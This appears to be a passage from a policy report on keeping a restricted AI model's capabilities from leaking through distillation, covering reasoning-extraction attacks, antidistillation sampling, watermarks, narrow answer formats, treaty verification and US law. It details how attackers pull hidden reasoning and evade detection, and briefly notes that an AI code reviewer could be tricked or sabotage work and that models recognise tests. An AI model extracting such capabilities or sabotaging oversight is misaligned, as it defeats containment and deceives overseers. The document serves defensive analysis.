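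As a compromise, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning but show users a summary of it along with the full answer. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries also make a model less likely to repeat a memorised password. How well summaries protect a model's capabilities is in dispute.

### Whether a student can learn from summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which student models learned more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries. An Astra-class model, one of OpenAI's strongest, did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same starting model, one on the exact traces and the other on the summaries that users see, and gave both copies a light round of reinforcement learning.

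The scores come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security test. The scores are percentages, measured with the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Summaries, before reinforcement learning | Exact traces, before | Summaries, after reinforcement learning | Exact traces, after |
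|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Javaheri and colleagues found almost no such gap. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on an open teacher's mathematics solutions, either in full or reconstructed from summaries. The student trained on reconstructions was behind at first. After reinforcement learning, it essentially caught up on the two harder tests, although it sometimes forgot more on an easier one. The results were similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had obtained these two models' hidden reasoning for comparison and disclosed this to the companies.

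The two experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | OpenAI | Javaheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Programming and security | Mathematics |
| Student | Presumably much larger than 3 billion weights, given its scores | At most 3 billion weights |
| Further training | Light reinforcement learning | A standard reinforcement learning run |
| Treatment of summaries | Apparently used as written | Another model filled in the missing steps |
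| Gap after further training | 8 to 10 points | Almost none |

How much capability leaks through a summary probably depends a lot on the subject. A summary of a short mathematics solution can keep every important step, but a summary of a long search for a software flaw has to leave out most of the search. Missing steps are also easier to fill in when a small model can nearly solve the problem.

The amount of further training may explain some of the rest. In OpenAI's experiment, even a light round of reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the two students in relative terms. The score of the student trained on summaries rose from 68% to 73% of the other student's on ExploitBench, and from 11% to 80% on SEC-bench Pro. With more reinforcement learning, the gap might have narrowed further or levelled off. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

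OpenAI's result also reversed when the students could use only about 16,000 tokens. The student trained on summaries then scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. The student trained on traces had probably learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens.

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, add evidence from long tasks in which an agent operates software. They trained a Qwen student with 4 billion weights on the actions and summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning, shows to any user. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test set that uses simulated everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems.

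This shows that summaries and actions are enough for a large improvement outside mathematics, although the student might have learned even more from exact traces. In another comparison, with an open Qwen model as the teacher, the same student reached 18% on AppWorld from actions alone and 35% when it also had short summaries of the reasoning.

On the hardest security work, exact traces are probably more useful than summaries for copying the model's capabilities, so it makes sense for a custodian to hide them. But publishing summaries still leaks a lot of capability. The custodian could withhold the summaries too, and for agent tasks it could keep the record of actions inside the facility and return only the finished repair.

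### Keeping hidden reasoning hidden

Withholding the traces helps only if users can't extract them. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to draw out their reasoning. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, check the request, the response, and the text that a model sends to outside software, where reasoning might leak unnoticed. The interface ties each piece of protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone changes the earlier messages.

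OpenAI tested these protections with six attacking models that adapted their approach to the replies. When the attackers tried to obtain the reasoning behind earlier questions, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For the reasoning behind the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

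That is an impressive improvement. At 54%, someone who wanted 1,000 traces, as many as the *s1* student needed, would have to make fewer than 1,900 attempts. At 0.2%, they would need about 500,000, which would take the sealed service with 200 users 25 days. (This assumes that real attackers do about as well as the models in the test.)

The 0.2% doesn't measure how much capability leaks, because an attack counts as a success only if it reveals protected reasoning, and the student in *CoT-Proxy* learned from outputs that OpenAI shows to everyone. The comparison also changes the model and the protections at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. 日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI didn't publish the share of honest requests that its protections block.

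Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, although users may have to pay for a blocked request. At a rate of 0.1%, the sealed service would wrongly flag 20 honest requests a day, few enough for a person to review.

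Restricting outputs also burdens honest users in other ways. Software that works with a model often shortens or edits a long conversation to save money. With OpenAI's newest models, such an edit discards the later reasoning, so the model has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people who run agents need the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A custodian can partly meet this objection by watching the traces inside the facility and stopping the agent when something looks wrong, though the user would have to trust the custodian to notice.

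### Degrading the text

Instead of hiding text, a custodian can try to make it harmful to learn from. Savani and colleagues proposed the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It changes the probabilities from which the model picks each token, in favour of tokens that would make a student worse:

$$\text{new probability of token } i \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\log q_i}{T} + \lambda \Delta_i\right)$$

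Here $q_i$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. The number $\Delta_i$ is an estimate of how much a student's loss on a chosen task would rise if the student trained on token $i$. The custodian sets $\lambda$, the strength of the defence, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary sampling.

The custodian doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it uses a small proxy student with weights $\theta$. It first finds the direction $g$ in which a change of weights increases the proxy's loss fastest. Then, for each possible token,

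$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{\log p_i(\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p_i(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $p_i$ is the proxy's probability for the token and $\epsilon$ is a small number. If moving the weights in the harmful direction makes a token more likely, then training on that token pushes the weights in the harmful direction. The custodian only has to run the proxy twice per token, which is much cheaper than training it on every candidate.

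Suppose a problem says that half of 48 apples are red, and the teacher is choosing the first word of its solution. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $T = 1$ and some invented values of $\Delta_i$, the probabilities change like this:

| Token | Ordinary probability | $\Delta_i$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 0.70 | −1 | 0.40 |
| Halve | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Double | 0.05 | 3 | 0.21 |

"Halve" is just as good as "divide" for the reader, so that part of the change does no harm. However, the teacher is now four times as likely to make a mistake. A custodian would want only the harmless changes, but can't use the formula to tell them apart from the errors.

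The measured results have the same flaw. In a talk on the method, one of its developers described a setting that left the teacher with 80% accuracy and lowered a student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked normal, but fragments of computer-protocol code appeared in problems about schoolchildren's money. Libon and colleagues reported that the student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20% of its own. They also found that simple cleaning of the collected text, with no extra queries, restored a significant part of the student's lost accuracy.

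Further training restored more of the students' performance. Javaheri and colleagues applied the defence at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and trained a student with half a billion weights on each set of outputs. The defence seemed to work right after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings were almost level with a student trained on undefended text. They were also ahead of one that had skipped distillation, so the degraded text had still helped them. At the strongest setting, the damage to the student lasted, but the teacher was also nearly useless to everyone.

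Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial provider, because its customers would leave for a better model. A custodian during a halt has no competitors, so it could accept a larger loss. But accepting one would be a poor choice in the case of the water utility, because the added errors could end up in its control program.

*Antidistillation sampling* also has relatives that try to avoid this cost. One of them, DOGe, retrains the last layer of the teacher to write text that students learn badly from, but its text is sometimes unnatural and the custodian can't adjust its strength without retraining. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher alone and have a second model rewrite its reasoning. The rewriting has to satisfy two conditions:

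$$\text{student's accuracy on original traces} - \text{student's accuracy on rewritten traces} > \delta$$

$$\text{teacher's original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after rewriting} \le \epsilon$$

with $\delta$ large and $\epsilon$ small. To find good instructions for the rewriting model, a third model proposes candidates. The researchers train proxy students on the results and feed back how much each candidate hurt them.

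The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's own accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. Jiang's paraphrasing had no such effect, presumably because it aimed only to vary the wording, while Ma and colleagues searched for rewriting that harms students' accuracy.

This looks like the most promising of the degrading methods, but Libon and colleagues list it among the defences that researchers have tested only against an attacker who asks each question once and doesn't clean the data. Its effect after reinforcement learning is unknown, and an attacker can use the final answers, which are still correct, as reference answers for that training. The method may also make the output less useful to people, even if the teacher stays accurate. Someone who needs to check the reasoning, such as the engineer before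 installing a repair, may learn as poorly from the rewritten version as a student model does.

### Marking the text

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's outputs that someone with a secret key can detect. A student model trained on marked text may pick up the pattern. An inspector who finds it in an outside model's outputs then has evidence, unavailable from the query log, that the outside model learned from the sealed one.

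One common design uses the key to select half of the vocabulary at each position and makes the model favour those tokens slightly. Ordinary text contains about 50% selected tokens. If a suspect model writes $n$ tokens and $g$ of them are selected, the inspector calculates

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

which measures how far the count is from chance. With 560 selected tokens out of 1,000, $z$ is 3.8, and an innocent model would score that high about once in 13,000 tests. A student that has picked up only a faint trace, say 52%, would look innocent after 1,000 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, $z$ would be 4. The inspector can therefore make up for a weak mark by collecting more text.

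Diao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such traces survived in a student model even when only a small part of its training text was watermarked. But these watermarks change the model's choice of words, and rephrasing the text often destroys them. Ma and colleagues add that they raise too many false alarms, so an accused developer can plausibly deny the accusation. False alarms matter more as inspectors test more models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, testing 5,000 public models would produce about 50 false accusations.

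Ma and colleagues instead have the rewriting model hide an association between a trigger and a target in the reasoning. A student trained on this text tends to respond to the trigger with the target. They report reliable detection after a few queries to the suspect model, with essentially no false alarms. Testing several pairs can make false alarms this rare. If an unrelated model would produce the right target by accident once in 1,000 tries, it would match three independent pairs by accident once in a billion.

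Marks don't prevent leakage, since the inspector finds them only after somebody has trained a model and made it available to query. They also don't show how the text reached the developer. If the software company publishes the water utility's repair with a mark in it, an innocent developer may collect it from the web. A custodian could give every approved user a different mark to learn whose answers had been used for training, but the answers would need to contain enough text to hold the mark, and a grader's score or a one-sentence research result is too short.

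### Giving different users the same random choices

Diao and colleagues try to make pooled answers less useful without changing what any one user gets. The software that picks each token normally uses fresh random numbers for every answer. Their method, lossless anti-distillation sampling, instead calculates the numbers from the query's general meaning and how many times the user has asked about that subject. Two users who each ask their third question about pump controllers therefore get answers made with the same random numbers.

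Suppose a flaw has ten equally good repairs, and the model picks one at random. If 20 users ask about it, their answers would normally cover about nine of the ten. Under the defence, all 20 would get the same repair if they asked in the same way. Each user still gets a repair drawn fairly from the ten, and a user who asked again would get a fresh draw.

The simplest version of the theory ignores differences between prompts. In this version, $K$ users who each send $T$ queries have only $T$ different answers in total, so the gap between a student's training error and its error on new data shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$.

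For the contractor who collected answers from 20 firms, that would cancel the whole 4.5-fold benefit of pooling. When prompts differ, the size of the effect depends on how much the queries about the task vary. Diao and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen teacher with 397 billion weights and three much smaller students, whose accuracy in mathematics and programming fell.

The contractor would probably lose much less than the formula implies. Each firm sends its own software, so the answers would differ even with identical random numbers, and that variety makes the collection valuable. A single user who patiently collects a training set isn't affected.

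The method also isn't lossless for people who work together. Three engineers might separately ask the model the same question to see whether it gives the same answer each time. The defence would make their answers agree more often than they should, and the engineers might mistake this agreement for confirmation. A custodian with 200 users could warn them about this or let a team ask repeatedly from one account.

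### Narrow answer formats

All of these methods leave users with full answers. A custodian can go much further and allow only a number, a choice from a list, or a yes or no. If each of the sealed service's 20,000 daily queries returned only a yes or no, the day's output would be 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. Its ordinary answers come to 80 megabytes a day, 32,000 times as much.

This would make it impossible to copy the model's reasoning or writing. But the 2.5 kilobytes could still hold 20,000 grading labels. In the earlier example of software repairs, 300 choices between two options were enough to teach a student to write the correct repair almost every time. A day's labels could also score four or five attempts at each of the 4,417 tasks that DeepSeek built for its agents.

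Adding random errors wouldn't help much. If one answer in four were wrong, the student in that example would need about 600 choices instead of 300, and an honest user who asked whether a program was safe would be misled a quarter of the time.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal research results if the user supplies the ideas. If only one in 20 proposed training methods works at large scale, 20 answers would identify it and save the user 20 expensive tests. The answers can't introduce a method nobody has thought of, but outside researchers have many untested ideas.

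| What leaves the facility | Copying the model's answers | Writing training material | Grading and filtering | Research results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers, without traces or probabilities | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| A short final answer | Open for facts and narrow skills | Reference answers only | Open | Open for results that fit |
| A choice from the user's list | Open for that judgement only | Closed | Open | Picks the best of the user's ideas |
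| Yes or no | Open for that judgement only | Closed | Open | Confirms or rejects the user's ideas |
| One total for a large batch | Mostly closed | Closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

Copying is still partly possible, as the "copying" column shows, because a student model can learn to make a judgement from examples of it. If the sealed model labels each of 20,000 programs as flawed or not, someone could use those labels to train a flaw detector, but not a model that explains or repairs flaws.

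Honest users lose a lot with narrow formats, but perhaps less than it seems. If one of the 512 lines in the engineer's program has a flaw, nine more yes-or-no questions would find the line, because each question can rule out half of the remaining lines. The engineer would then have to write the repair without help. A radiologist who wants to know whether a scan needs a second look might need only a yes or no.

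Reporting only totals is a much better way to close the grading route. A safety regulator could submit 1,000 control programs and learn that 37 of them have a serious flaw, without learning which. That total contains at most ten bits of information. The custodian would have to stop users from submitting overlapping batches, since the difference between the totals for two batches that differ by one program would reveal the verdict on that program.

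Limiting what users can submit may work better than shrinking the answers further. A grader is useful for training only if the trainer can submit the student's attempts to it. If the custodian took programs directly from the utilities' equipment and gave one verdict on each, nobody could submit a student's work for grading. The verdicts could still help train a flaw detector, but there would be only one for each program in use.

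## Controlling who receives the outputs and what may be trained on them

Even the narrowest answer format gives its recipient some information, but a capability leaks only when a recipient trains on the output or acts on it. The custodian can therefore try to control who receives the outputs. Governments can also control training on them, which might reach people the custodian doesn't know about.

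### Vetting, reading rooms, delays and contracts

A custodian can vet its users, make them read answers on site, hold answers for review, or forbid certain kinds of reuse. These controls work very differently against each of the three routes.

| Control | Training on answers | Writing or grading training material | Applying research results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Keeps out most dishonest users | Keeps out most dishonest users | Little effect if honest users publish |
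| Reading on site | Nearly stops it | Nearly stops it if users can't bring in files | Little effect, since people remember ideas |
| Holding answers for review | Gives time to notice bulk collection | Gives time to notice bulk collection | Helps if reviewers recognise the idea |
| Contracts against reuse | Bind users but not strangers | Bind users but not strangers | Hard to write, since use is often the purpose |

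Vetting can fail even with a short list of users. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, which it had shared with only about 40 organisations. The same article describes a congressional committee's findings on resold accounts, including that top listings for access to Claude on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, showed 50,000 transactions. A custodian could make resale much harder by accepting queries only from supervised terminals. But the water utility's engineer would pass any background check and still forward the repair.

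The draft treaty already has a version of the reading room for inspectors, who may examine a developer's training data under supervision at the training facility but may not take data or storage devices away. Scher similarly suggests that researchers who might break the rules work in secured workplaces where nobody may bring a personal device. If users could only copy answers by hand, at 20 words a minute, copying the chemistry experiment's training set would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work, but copying down a better training method would take a minute.

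Reading rooms also don't suit the engineer, who needs the code itself. The custodian could install the repair directly on the utility's equipment, but the people who maintain that equipment could then read the code.

Holding answers back lets the custodian check them for suspicious patterns before releasing them. In the simulation mentioned earlier, the median delay in detecting distillation was about 90 days. If the custodian held every answer for that long, it would catch about half of such campaigns before releasing the first answer, but the utility would run a program with a known flaw for three months. A long hold makes more sense for research results, which are rarely urgent. The draft treaty would also have each country set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident, and a sealed model's users could report unexpected results in the same way.

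A contract could forbid users to train on answers, pass them on, or keep them after the job is done. Intelligence agencies have long had a similar rule, the originator control principle, under which a recipient needs the supplying agency's permission before sharing information. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for handling sensitive information under the treaty. Such a rule would stop a compliant hospital from selling its archive of explained diagnoses. A deadline for deleting answers would also help, because old answers become more dangerous as student models improve. But the custodian can't confirm that nobody kept a copy, and the contract doesn't bind a stranger who finds the repair on the web.

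### Checking what goes into training

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Several would apply to leakage from a sealed model, although Scher discusses research in general and has doubts about all of them.

One option is the query screening described earlier. Scher has two further doubts about it: users or models may disguise what they are doing, and running a model takes so few chips that the screening would have to cover nearly every relevant cluster. The second problem mostly disappears for a sealed model, as long as no copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Disguise remains a problem, and the chemistry experiment shows that a student model can gain a restricted skill from questions that need no disguise.

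Another option is to review the data that developers train on. Inspectors would first have to confirm that a developer really used the data it showed them. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but Scher says these methods need more work. Inspectors could then enforce a limit on synthetic data by running software that detects AI-written text.

Software that looks for AI-written text in training data would work best against direct copying of the sealed model's text. It would find nothing if the sealed model had only labelled human documents as worth keeping or discarding. If the sealed model had graded a student model's attempts, the software would detect AI-written text, but all of it would be the student's. Inspectors would therefore need to know the source of the labels and scores as well as the source of the text.

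Scher acknowledges that it may be hard to define which improvements to training data a treaty should prohibit. A treaty could restrict which models may generate training data, or which subjects the data may cover. The chemistry experiment is a reason not to rely on subject alone. A ban on training on the sealed model's outputs would be much clearer, but inspectors would have to recognise those outputs, perhaps by a watermark. A developer could also break the ban unknowingly by collecting web pages that contain them, so it would be fairer to punish only people who knew what they were using.

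Reviewing training code is the most useful of these measures against leaked research results. Developers would submit the code for training runs on monitored clusters, and reviewers would check that every method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Scher considers this especially valuable because a covert group that discovers a method on a few hidden chips will probably want a large monitored cluster to exploit it. An AI could review the code without showing it to human inspectors, but the inspectors would have to verify that every review took place, that nobody had tricked the AI, and that the AI wasn't sabotaging the work.

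If a user publishes a training method that the sealed model suggested, the method becomes known, and a later developer could use it without failing the review. To prevent this, reviewers would need a fixed list of methods from before the halt, plus any they had approved since.

Finally, inspectors could test models for unexplained gains in capability. If a halt restricts both compute and research, models shouldn't improve much, so a sudden improvement is a reason to investigate. These tests could reveal leakage by any of the three routes, because inspectors can detect a new skill without knowing how the model acquired it.

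But the inspectors need access to the model, so this method doesn't work against a secret project. Scher also points out that researchers can't reliably predict a model's capability from what went into it, and that models increasingly recognise tests. Unexpectedly high scores can also have innocent explanations. For example, Scher and colleagues note that a new way of writing prompts could greatly improve an old model's score on an important test.

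### Clusters too small to find

Reviews of data, code and models work only on training that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge for the whole scheme. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

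People who distil a sealed model may not need to hide. By the earlier estimate, training DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student model on R1's answers would take about 8 × 10^20 operations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the sixteen H100s that anyone may keep undeclared could finish that in 14 hours. Someone who has already collected the answers may need only this one short training run, whereas a covert laboratory doing its own research has to run many experiments, each of which might attract attention.

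Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best tools against covert projects. Rewards might encourage whistleblowers. The US securities regulator, for example, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But a whistleblower has to know about the project, and one person with a collection of answers could train a student model without telling anyone.

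Scher warns that this problem will get worse if AI systems become good at AI research before a treaty takes effect. Until then, a covert project needs both chips and experts, and there are few enough top experts to watch. Once AI can do the experts' work, the project needs only chips. A sealed model that leaked its research skills into a small student model could also remove the need for experts during a halt.

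### The draft treaty's rules on data and methods

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not mention distillation or limit synthetic data, but some of its rules could cover both. Its definition of a training run includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The agreement also lists data generation among the "methods used to create frontier models", a category that matters for medium-sized runs (10^22 to 10^24 operations).

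A developer planning such a run must get the inspectors' approval and give the Coalition Technical Body all its training code and supervised access to all its training data. The code may use only techniques on the Body's whitelist. During training, the Body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can pause the run if the model seems worrying. The Body could keep distillation from a sealed model off the whitelist, and inspectors who saw the training data would have a fair chance of noticing such distillation.

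None of these rules apply below 10^22 operations, and training DeepSeek's student model would take only a twelfth of that. In an emergency, the Body's Director-General can lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days, after which the change needs the Executive Council's approval. But a threshold low enough to cover this student would also cover a lot of harmless academic work.

The draft's research restrictions might cover some smaller runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the Body would divide restricted research into controlled work, which it reviews, and prohibited work, which nobody may do, assist or share. Restricted research includes training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Distilling a sealed model is arguably such a method, but distillation is an old technique, and using it isn't obviously research. A clause that named distillation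 would settle whether the restrictions cover it.

The commentary on the draft also suggests that members could stop countries outside the treaty from querying AI models over the internet. That would keep those countries from using a sealed model directly, but they could still read whatever its users published.

### Whose operations count

A cap on training compute misses most of the computation behind a distilled model unless it includes the teacher. DeepSeek's student illustrates how much this matters. R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and running a model takes about two operations per weight used. Writing the 800,000 samples, or about 4 billion tokens, therefore took roughly

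$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 3 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

The draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. Whether the student would comply depends on what counts:

| What the rule counts | Operations | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student on the samples | 8 × 10^20 | 125 times below |
| The same, plus running the teacher | 1.1 × 10^21 | 90 times below |
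| The same, plus training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 | 40 times above |

The draft has no clause that adds the teacher's operations, so the first row applies.

The European Union's AI Act counts somewhat more, because it includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, and the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models do the same. That rule is sensible, but it only raises the count to the figure in the second row of the table. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. The Qwen model that DeepSeek started from took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. Training it on R1's samples took around 0.02% of that, or 0.03% including the compute used to generate the samples.

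New York's legislature addressed distillation in the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models that it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, as well as any model distilled from one of these using more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. California defines frontier models by their training compute and has no separate distillation clause. The June version therefore shows how such a clause could work, but is a less reliable guide to New York's current law.

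The clause would do little for containment under a halt. At $3 per H100-hour, even a run of 10^24 operations would cost only about $840,000, so every training run that the draft treaty allows would fall below the $5 million threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 wouldn't have counted as teachers either, because by Kaplan's account they took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill also defined distillation as a kind of supervised learning, which leaves out a student trained by reinforcement learning on a sealed model's grades.

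Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total would put a developer 40 times over the limit if its web data included a single page written by R1. Dividing the teacher's compute among all its outputs wouldn't work either, because each answer's share would shrink as more people used the teacher. For a sealed model, it would be simpler to require permission for any deliberate training on its outputs, however small the run.

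### What American law gives the developer

Most existing law on distillation concerns the developer's commercial interests. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines the claims an American developer might bring and finds most of them weak.

Copyright, patent and trade secret law are poorly suited to preventing distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Copyright doesn't protect text without enough human authorship, and a distiller never copies the developer's code. Training on a model's answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method. The owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to keep it secret, but a public service gives its ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

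Distillation often breaches a developer's terms of service, but a breach of contract isn't theft, and since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, it generally isn't a computer crime either. Sokhansanj sees a better case against people who use false accounts or other people's credentials to regain access after a developer has cut them off.

Part of this analysis is already out of date. Sokhansanj thought the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could get hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. In September, OpenAI reported the campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj also cited DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude as a sign that a company could build a leading model with little distillation. Anthropic later counted more than 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in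 two weeks.

A sealed model would also fit trade secret law better than a public service does. Only vetted users receive its answers, and the custodian can make them sign confidentiality agreements. But trade secret protection would probably end for any answer that a user published with the custodian's permission.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum on distillation to the heads of federal departments and agencies, as Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. It promises to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help the companies coordinate, develop good defensive practices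 with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The office also calls distillation a "vital part" of creating open models when the use is legitimate.

A day earlier, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it and the government to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The government had not listed them by October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Later that month, members of both parties backed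 another bill, which would direct a federal standards agency to write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Critics say the Model Theft Act relies too much on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at will. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a proposal to limit the act to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and a demand that the government publish a summary of its evidence against everyone on the list.

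Both suggestions seem reasonable for a law about commercial competition. For a sealed model, though, a law that applied only where there was account fraud would exclude the most worrying cases, such as the contractor who collects repairs from 20 approved firms without using an account.

### Property and containment

A law can protect a developer's property without containing a capability, and the reverse is also true.

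| Case | Does the developer have a legal claim? | Does it break containment? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival uses false accounts to copy a model's customer service skills | Probably | No, if those skills aren't restricted |
| The developer distils its own sealed model into a new product | No, since it consented | Yes, if the product gains restricted skills |
| A contractor trains a flaw-finding model on 20 firms' repairs | Perhaps, under the firms' contracts | Yes |
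| A stranger trains the same kind of model on published repairs | Probably not | Yes |

The second case shows the difference most clearly. Companies routinely distil their own models, as Meta did with Behemoth, and property law lets an owner do this or sell permission to others. A containment rule would have to bind the owner too. It would also have to bind people who obtained the answers honestly, so stronger property rights wouldn't be enough. Sokhansanj opposes such rights anyway, because they would help a few large developers stop others from learning from their models. He would prefer that the government study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and consider stronger measures if the risk proves real.

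A court can award a developer money for lost sales, but that doesn't remove a skill from a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Containment depends on preventing the training, or at least on finding the student model before anyone releases it.

The draft treaty's research rules come closer to containment than property law does, because they forbid sharing prohibited research regardless of who owns it. They would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

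A ban on training with a sealed model's answers might be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing them, since people could still read and discuss the text. But anyone with sixteen H100s who was willing to break the law could also get the text and train on it.
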